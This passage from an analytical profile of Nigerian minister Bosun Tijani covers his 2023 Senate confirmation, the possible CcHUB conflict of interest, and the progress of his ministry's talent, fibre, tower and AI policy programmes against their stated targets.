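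Senators may also have made part of the decision in private. They met behind closed doors for almost two hours before that day's screening. In March 2025, in remarks published by the president's office (State House, 2025), Akpabio recalled that senators had at first said they could not have Tijani, and that he persuaded them in a closed session to give "this young man an opportunity". He spoke at a dinner for Tinubu's birthday and credited the outcome to the Senate's trust in Tinubu's judgement, so he had reason to tell a flattering story. But his account would explain why the session ended easily after looking so difficult.

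### The argument over the posts

Opposition to Tijani began before the hearing and came mostly from Tinubu's party, the APC. On 4 August, Akintaro (2023) reported in *Tech community worries as opposition mounts against ministerial nominee, Bosun Tijani* that party members were circulating posts from as far back as 2016 and asking the Senate to reject him. TheCable reported that others wanted Tinubu to withdraw the nomination. Bashir Ahmad, a former aide to Buhari, sarcastically congratulated Tijani and said he hoped he would get two-thirds of the ministries, since he knew how to fix everything.

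Their better argument was about consistency. Tijani had said that people who helped to keep an APC president in power were dishonest, and he was now accepting a job from the next APC president. A party may reasonably expect some loyalty from its ministers, and a president may reasonably weigh that when choosing them. The Senate has a less obvious reason to do so when the president has already read the posts and nominated him anyway. Bamidele told colleagues that Tinubu knew about Tijani's support for the protests.

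On the other side, TechCabal's *Bosun Tijani apologises for past tweets during ministerial screening* argued that critics offered a place in government should be judged on competence and record, not on their opinions. It also argued that other citizens might keep quiet about the government in case they wanted a public job later. People in the technology industry told Akintaro that Tijani had written as a private citizen who wanted the country to work. A pro-Tijani youth group quoted in Leadership's *Anti-APC Remarks* (2023) told APC members that he could help the party win over young Nigerians.

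TechCabal's worry seems fair to me only in part if "opinions" includes calling senators morons, which any legislature would resent.

Neither the Senate nor Tijani separated the insult from the criticism. His apology covered both the abuse and his complaint about Nigeria's reputation, a complaint many Nigerian travellers would share. The Arise television journalist Rufai Oseni objected that senators had worked to make Tijani apologise for his convictions when they could have asked him how to develop technology. Oseni contrasted this with their refusal to examine a petition against another nominee, Nasir El-Rufai. That comparison was weaker after Monday, when the Senate left El-Rufai and two others unconfirmed over security clearance.

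### Merit and connections

The Guardian Nigeria reported that Tijani told the Senate he had no "political godfather", or powerful patron, and thanked Tinubu for choosing him on merit. The hearing is weak evidence for either claim. Senators had his CV and posts and could judge whether he was qualified, but they did not question Tinubu or his advisers, and the press accounts mention no senator who disputed the claims.

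Tijani was one of three nominees from Ogun. Wale Edun, who became finance minister, had already filled the state's guaranteed place in the first batch, so the rule that each state must have a minister does not explain Tijani's nomination.

Tinubu explained his choice at the 2025 dinner. He said close confidants had read the posts and told him "No, never", but he thought Tijani was talented and that his frustration might drive him to contribute more. Tijani said at the dinner that they had never met before the appointment. A similar account of internal resistance had appeared in 2023, when an unnamed insider told ITEdgeNews that some of Tinubu's keenest supporters opposed the choice but the president wanted it regardless.

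If the two men had never met, somebody probably suggested Tijani's name, but none of these accounts identifies who. Even if he was chosen on merit, politics may also have played a part. His reputation as a critic and his following among young people in technology both made him useful to a new president.

### Whether he was the first from the technology industry

When Tinubu announced the portfolios, TechCabal's *Bosun Tijani named minister of communications and digital economy* described Tijani as the first "member of the tech ecosystem" to reach the cabinet. It contrasted him with civil servants and career politicians such as his predecessor, Isa Pantami, who had run the government's information technology agency.

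This is true only if "ecosystem" means start-ups, which is probably what TechCabal meant. Omobola Johnson, communication technology minister from 2011 to 2015, had previously headed the Nigerian business of Accenture, a consulting firm that does much of its work in technology. Ade-John, who took the oath on the same day as Tijani, also came from information technology, but neither minister had made a career in start-ups.

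Start-up founders had held public roles before, but lower ones. Iyinoluwa Aboyeji, a co-founder of Andela and Flutterwave, had joined an advisory council on industrial policy under acting president Yemi Osinbajo, according to Techpoint Africa. Obi Ozor, who ran the logistics company Kobo360, had become transport commissioner in Enugu's state government a week earlier. Tijani therefore has a good claim to be the first federal minister from Nigeria's start-up world, though he is probably not the first from its technology industry.

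### The handover at CcHUB

Tijani could not legally keep running CcHUB as a minister, because the constitution's code of conduct bars full-time public officers from helping to manage any private business except a farm. CcHUB's *Co-creation Hub appoints new Managing Director* (2023) announced Ojoma Ochai's appointment on 14 December 2023, almost four months after Tijani took the oath. Ochai had led the hub's work with the creative industries and had almost 20 years' experience in that field and in technology. Funke Opeke, who chaired CcHUB's board, welcomed the appointment. Opeke had founded MainOne, the company that laid Yaba's fibre-optic cable.

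It is unclear whether Tijani kept a stake in CcHUB. The announcement calls him the "former CEO" but does not mention ownership, and the biography the ITU used in 2026 does not make this clear either. The ban on managing a business does not stop a minister from owning shares in one, although a separate rule forbids officials from letting their personal interests conflict with their duties. He would have had to list any shares in his declaration of assets.

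At the hearing, Tijani said he had no stake in "these businesses", but he was talking about start-ups that his fund had backed. CcHUB itself took shares in start-ups, so if he owned part of the hub, he would also have had an indirect interest in them. Whether he owned part of it matters more for a communications minister than for most other ministers, because his ministry's decisions affect both the hub and the companies it has invested in.

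## Work as minister since August 2023, from government figures and outside assessments

Tijani's ministry sets policy for telecommunications, information technology and postal services, but other public bodies carry out most of the work. The Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC) regulates phone and internet companies. The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) promotes the use of technology and houses the government's AI centre, NCAIR. The data protection commission, the postal service and two state-owned network companies, Galaxy Backbone and Nigerian Communications Satellite, also answer to the ministry.

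Tijani set out his plans in a strategic blueprint in 2023. *Nigeria's AI Moment* (Esene, 2026) lists the blueprint's five pillars as knowledge; policy; infrastructure; innovation, entrepreneurship and capital; and trade. The article is closer to advocacy than reporting, and it is unclear whether Esene works for the ministry. It is most useful for Tijani's own words and for what his supporters count as achievements.

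Tijani made his broadest claim for the results on 4 August 2026, after briefing Tinubu. He said the communications sector had contributed 16–18% of GDP when the government took office and was now "tracking close to 21 per cent", according to allAfrica (2026). It is hard to know how much of the increase to credit to his programmes. Tijani thanked Tinubu for a "slight adjustment in tariff", but in January 2025 the NCC had let phone companies raise their prices by up to 50%, which increases the sector's revenue without connecting anyone new. Nigeria also rebased its GDP figures in 2025, so shares from before and after that change are not directly comparable.

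### Three million technical workers

The 3 Million Technical Talent programme (3MTT) began in late 2023 and aims to train three million Nigerians in technical skills. The latest figures come from George Akume, the Secretary to the Government of the Federation, whose representative read them out at a technology conference in Abuja on 31 August 2026. About 1.87 million people from all 774 local government areas had registered, and the programme had trained more than 125,000 of them, according to ThisDay's *FG Canvasses Increased Investment in AI to Drive Digital Economy* (2026). Their subjects included cloud computing, AI, cybersecurity and software engineering.

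That is about 4% of the target after nearly three years. At the same average pace, 3MTT would need over 60 more years to train the rest. The pace may pick up, because a new programme has to find trainers first. About 14 others had signed up for each person trained, so a lack of demand is clearly not holding it back. Akume's figures did not include the cost or the number of trainees who went on to technical jobs. The number in technical jobs matters more for his stated aim of a workforce that makes digital products instead of only using them.

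### Fibre-optic cable and rural towers

Project BRIDGE is a $2 billion plan to lay 90,000 km of fibre-optic cable, reaching every state, local government area and ward. Prompt News' *FG's Digital Project to Deliver 90,000 Kilometres of Fibre Across 36 States* (2026) reports that this would take Nigeria's main network from about 35,000 km to 125,000 km and connect more than 200,000 schools, health facilities and other sites. The network is open-access, meaning any telecoms company can rent capacity on it. O'Grady's *Nigeria's Project BRIDGE enters a new phase* reports that an independent company, Bridge Open Access, will oversee the work.

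The timetable moved several times in the second half of 2026:

| Date | Source | Timetable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 August | Tijani, after briefing Tinubu | Laying starts "in a few weeks' time" |
| 26 August | Anuforo, in The Sun | Work starts in October |
| 22 September | Tijani, to Onukwue of Semafor | Three years to build, not the five first planned |
| 9 October | Nentawe Yilwatda, a politician, in Prompt News | Finished by 2028 |
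| 4 December | Tanner, in Developing Telecoms | Construction under way after a ceremony in Katsina |

A few months' slippage is minor for a project of this size. The 2028 finishing date is more doubtful, because three years from September 2026 would end in September 2029. Finishing in three years would require laying an average of 82 km of new cable every day. For comparison, the cable that MainOne laid around Yaba in 2013, with CcHUB's help, totalled 27 km. Tinubu's current term ends in May 2027, so most of the construction will fall in the next presidential term, whether or not he wins again.

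People in the industry and the press have criticised the delay. ThisDay's *FG Urged to Accelerate Fibre Rollout Project Delivery to Close Connectivity Gap* (2026) reports on an investment forum in Abuja that the NCC helped to organise and a representative of Tijani attended. The forum's closing statement urged the government to speed up Project BRIDGE, improve the power supply for digital infrastructure and help telecoms companies borrow more cheaply. Anuforo (2026), in *Will 90,000km fibre move Nigeria from buffering to better browsing?*, asked whether the plan would bring better and cheaper internet or was "just another flowery promise". Tijani responded in August that the government had now raised the money and completed the contracts.

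More cable does not automatically make internet access cheaper. ThisDay (2026) reported in July 2026 that Nigeria had 154 million mobile internet subscriptions and 156,662 fixed wired ones. Most people will therefore use the new fibre only indirectly, through phone masts connected to it. How much they benefit depends on whether mobile companies rent the capacity and pass on any savings.

The ministry has a separate plan for 3,700 telecoms towers in places with no signal, which it expects to reach more than 20 million people. Tijani said in August that raising the capital had taken "a lot of time". In September he promised at least 200 working towers by December, each serving 5,000 to 10,000 people, allAfrica reported. He opened the first, in Abia State, in mid-October, according to Oko (2026) in *FG to deploy 3,700 telecom towers to connect 20m Nigerians*, with about eleven weeks left to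 complete the other 199.

Even the full 3,700 towers may not be enough. If they were spread evenly over the country, each local government area would get fewer than five. Benjamin Kalu, who represents Abia's Bende area in parliament, identified 16 more places there that needed coverage. Politicians often ask for more than their share, but Bende is unlikely to be the only area with many places that need coverage.

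### The digital economy bill

The ministry proposed the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill in 2024. It would give electronic contracts, signatures and time-stamps the same legal weight as paper ones and require government bodies to digitise their services. It would also set minimum standards for consumer protection and for settling disputes online.

ThisDay's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* reports remarks by Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate committee on technology and cybersecurity. In July 2026 he said the bill had reached its third reading and would become law "in the next few weeks". It does not appear to have become law by early December. Salisu said he had amended the bill in 2024 and again in 2026, the second time to match a United Nations convention on cybercrime.

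The bill also contains the ministry's most concrete plans for regulating AI. It would sort AI systems into four or five categories, with different requirements for deploying each, and would cover service providers based abroad. Its effect will depend largely on which systems fall into the strictest category and who checks them. Salisu said the 78-page text "cannot be flawless" and would need further review.

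### The AI strategy and the Nigerian-language model

It is unclear when Nigeria's national AI strategy took effect. The title of NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story* (2026), published in April, implies a start in 2024, when the ministry was drafting it. The entry in the OECD's policy database, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), gives a publication date of September 2025 and a period of 2025 to 2029. But in March 2026 Tijani said the strategy would go to the National Assembly for final approval within a week or two, according to The Unknown Nigeria Blog's *Nigeria Moves To Formalise AI Governance With National Strategy* (2026).

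These dates can all be right if the ministry drafted the strategy in 2024, published it in 2025 and then sought the legislature's endorsement. It is unclear whether the legislature has endorsed it. Ministries can follow a strategy without a vote, but the government needs legislation, such as the digital economy bill, to impose penalties on companies.

NCAIR's list of results includes ₦12 billion for digital economy research clusters, a scheme that supports 45 researchers and start-ups, and six language models made in Nigeria. The list covers good news about AI in Nigeria generally, including some that the strategy did not cause. One entry is a prize for the group Data Science Nigeria at a conference in Austria in 2024, when the strategy was at most a draft.

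The best-known result is N-ATLAS, an open-source language model backed by the government. In November 2026 Tijani said that it could communicate in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, Ibibio and accented English. It could help people who are not comfortable in standard English to use public services. Judging it would require knowing how it compares with commercial models in the same languages and which services have adopted it. The ministry has since launched ATLAS Umoja, which extends the idea to languages across Africa. Countries would pool what each of them has, an approach similar to the "distributed innovation" that Tijani favoured at CcHUB.

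In June 2026 the government also opened the Nigeria AI Scaling Hub, with a $7.5 million fund for public sector innovation, according to *Nigeria inaugurates AI scaling hub, unveils $7.5m fund for public sector innovation* (Oluokun, 2026). Esene says the hub is meant to take AI tools that have worked in trials and expand their use in health, education and agriculture.

### The National AI Trust

The National AI Trust is Tijani's most unusual and least finished AI proposal. In February 2025 he announced that the Federal Executive Council, Nigeria's cabinet, had approved it. ITPulse's *Nigeria launches National Artificial Intelligence Trust* (2025) described the approval as a launch. Sixteen months later, on 12 June 2026, Tijani presented his "vision" for the trust at a two-day meeting in London hosted by Warwick Business School, where he had studied. Further meetings followed in Lagos on 29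 July and Abuja on 4 August.

The Trust would raise money, guide the responsible adoption of AI and steer investment towards important parts of the economy, according to iAfrica. TechandBiz describes it as an independent body of trustees and reports that the London meeting began its "operational design". Independence from the ministry could help the Trust keep its priorities when ministers change. But it would need secure funding and a clear rule for appointing trustees, or the government of the day could still control it.

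There is no sign yet of a law creating the Trust or of a budget for it. Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* lists the Trust's status since June 2026 as "under deliberation". CcHUB's *Shaping the Nigeria AI Trust* similarly refers to a body "being established under a presidential directive". A president can set up a committee or office by directive, but a later president can abolish it the same way.

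iAfrica names CcHUB as a partner in the London meeting, alongside the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity. CcHUB is a plausible choice because it has organised many such meetings and knows Nigeria's technology industry well. But Tijani led it for over a decade, and it is not publicly clear whether he still owns part of it. The ministry could settle most of the concern about CcHUB's role by explaining how it chose the organisation, what it paid, if anything, and whether the minister has an interest in it.

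### What Tijani says about AI

Tijani usually talks about AI in terms of economic development. At the Oxford Global Think Tank, in remarks reported on 3 November 2026, he named five things a country needs to benefit from it: connectivity; computing power and data infrastructure; data; skills and research; and policy and institutions. Jeremiah (2026), in *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive*, quotes him as saying that government can invest in the foundations but "it is businesses that will build the growth". He mentioned shared computing capacity for researchers as one of the government's contributions.

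His view of private investment is consistent with his belief at CcHUB that start-ups had to learn to raise their own money. It also suits a government with little to spend. The new National Digital Cloud Policy aims to attract $750 million of private money into cloud and data infrastructure within 24 months, a hundred times as much as the AI Scaling Hub's fund.

Others in the government put more weight on control. At the August conference, NITDA's head, Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, called AI "strategic infrastructure" and said that sovereignty should cover everything from internet connections and data centres to models. Tijani's support for a Nigerian-language model suggests that he shares some of this concern, but it can conflict with his aim of attracting private investors. Those investors may be foreign cloud companies, which would bring computing power to Nigeria while keeping control of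 it.

He says much less about risk. When he raises it in his reported remarks, he mainly calls for "responsible" adoption and good institutions, and he seldom names a particular harm. The ministry's plans go somewhat further than his speeches. The bill would regulate AI systems by category, and NCAIR reports that Nigeria contributed to the International AI Safety Report, an international review of the risks from advanced AI. His emphasis makes sense in a country where many people have no internet connection, but Nigerians with phones already use foreign AI systems, however far the ministry's own programmes have progressed.

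### The IMF's estimate

The most substantial outside assessment is the International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper *Unlocking the Potential* (2026), by Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, on AI in sub-Saharan Africa. It estimates that AI could raise the region's output by about 4% over ten years if electricity, internet access and digital skills improve, according to Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026). At current levels of preparedness, the gain would be only 0.2%, the IMF's researchers wrote in IPS's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026).

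Nairametrics' *Nigeria's AI boom depends on one thing government hasn't fixed* (2026) focuses on productivity, for which the paper's range is 0.2% to 2.1%, and places Nigeria at the bottom of that range today. (The 4% presumably also counts the extra investment that higher productivity would attract.) The method resembles one that the economist Daron Acemoglu used for the United States, which treats an economy as a collection of tasks. The gain is roughly the share of work that AI helps with, multiplied by the average saving on that work. In an invented example, if AI cut costs by 10% on tasks that make up 2% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.2%. With the same saving, AI would have to help with 21% of the economy to raise productivity by 2.1%.

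Power and internet connections matter so much to the result because people without them can't use AI for a task, however good it is. About half the region's population lacks reliable electricity, and only 38% of Africans used the internet in 2024, compared with 68% of people worldwide, according to Nairametrics (2026). Such estimates also rest on assumptions about what AI can do, which go out of date quickly. Better AI would raise the possible gain but would do little for a clinic without electricity.

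Tijani welcomed the paper. In a response that Esene quotes, he said it "strongly validates the direction of our Strategic Blueprint" because it calls for the same foundations of knowledge, sound policy, infrastructure, innovation and capital. The paper does call for these, and it mentions 3MTT as a step Nigeria is already taking, but the headings are broad enough to fit most countries' development plans. The IMF's agreement that Nigeria needs skills and fibre does not show that the ministry is delivering them fast enough, and the figure for current conditions suggests that much remains to be done.

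He also called the paper's recognition of Nigeria an encouraging signal of the country's readiness, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Tijani Welcomes IMF's Naming of Nigeria as a Leading African AI Economy*. The IMF listed Nigeria among the five economies in the region with the highest potential productivity gains, Aro-Lambo reports in *IMF Ranks Nigeria Among Top 5 AI Economies*. His reading stretches that finding, because a country can have a lot to gain from AI and still be badly prepared to use it.

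Esene also cites two international rankings in support. Nigeria came 38th of 135 countries, and first in Africa, in the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI. It also climbed 31 places to 72nd of 195 in Oxford Insights' index of how ready governments are to use AI. These rankings are better evidence about readiness than the IMF's list. But a country can do well on such indices partly by publishing strategies and setting up institutions, which Tijani's ministry has done more quickly than it has trained people or laid cable.

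### Government data that agencies do not share

*Government data silos threaten Nigeria's AI ambitions* (Eleanya, 2026) reports that eight major government agencies hold some of the country's most valuable data about its citizens, but keep it in largely separate databases and share little. This limits what the government could do with AI even if it had enough computing power. For instance, a system for finding people who qualify for a benefit but don't receive it would probably have to match records from several agencies.

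Tijani accepts that data matters, since it is one of his five foundations. So far the ministry has addressed it through other projects. The bill would require agencies to move their services online. In August Tijani also announced a new postcode system that would give every building its own code. He hoped to launch the system on 1 October and said that linking it to government identity databases would improve security and public services.

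Both could help, but neither solves the problem by itself. If each agency digitises its records in its own format, the result could be eight better databases that still do not connect. Linking them would also mean that one leak or one dishonest official could expose much more about a person. The data protection commission would have to be strong enough to police the sharing.

### Current and international roles

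Jeremiah's report still named Tijani as minister on 3 November 2026. He also holds several international posts, most of them with the ITU. He chairs its Council for 2026, co-chairs its advisory body on protecting undersea cables, and sits on a board that promotes innovation and entrepreneurship. He also sits on the commission for AI for Good, the ITU's programme on beneficial uses of AI, according to ITU's *H.E. Dr 'Bosun Tijani*. Time magazine put him on its 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, and the ministry and Warwick Business School both mentioned this when publicising the London meeting.

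He is also a trustee of UNITAR, the United Nations training institute. UNITAR's *Dr. Bosun Tijani* gives his term as August 2024 to July 2027, ending two months after Tinubu's current term.
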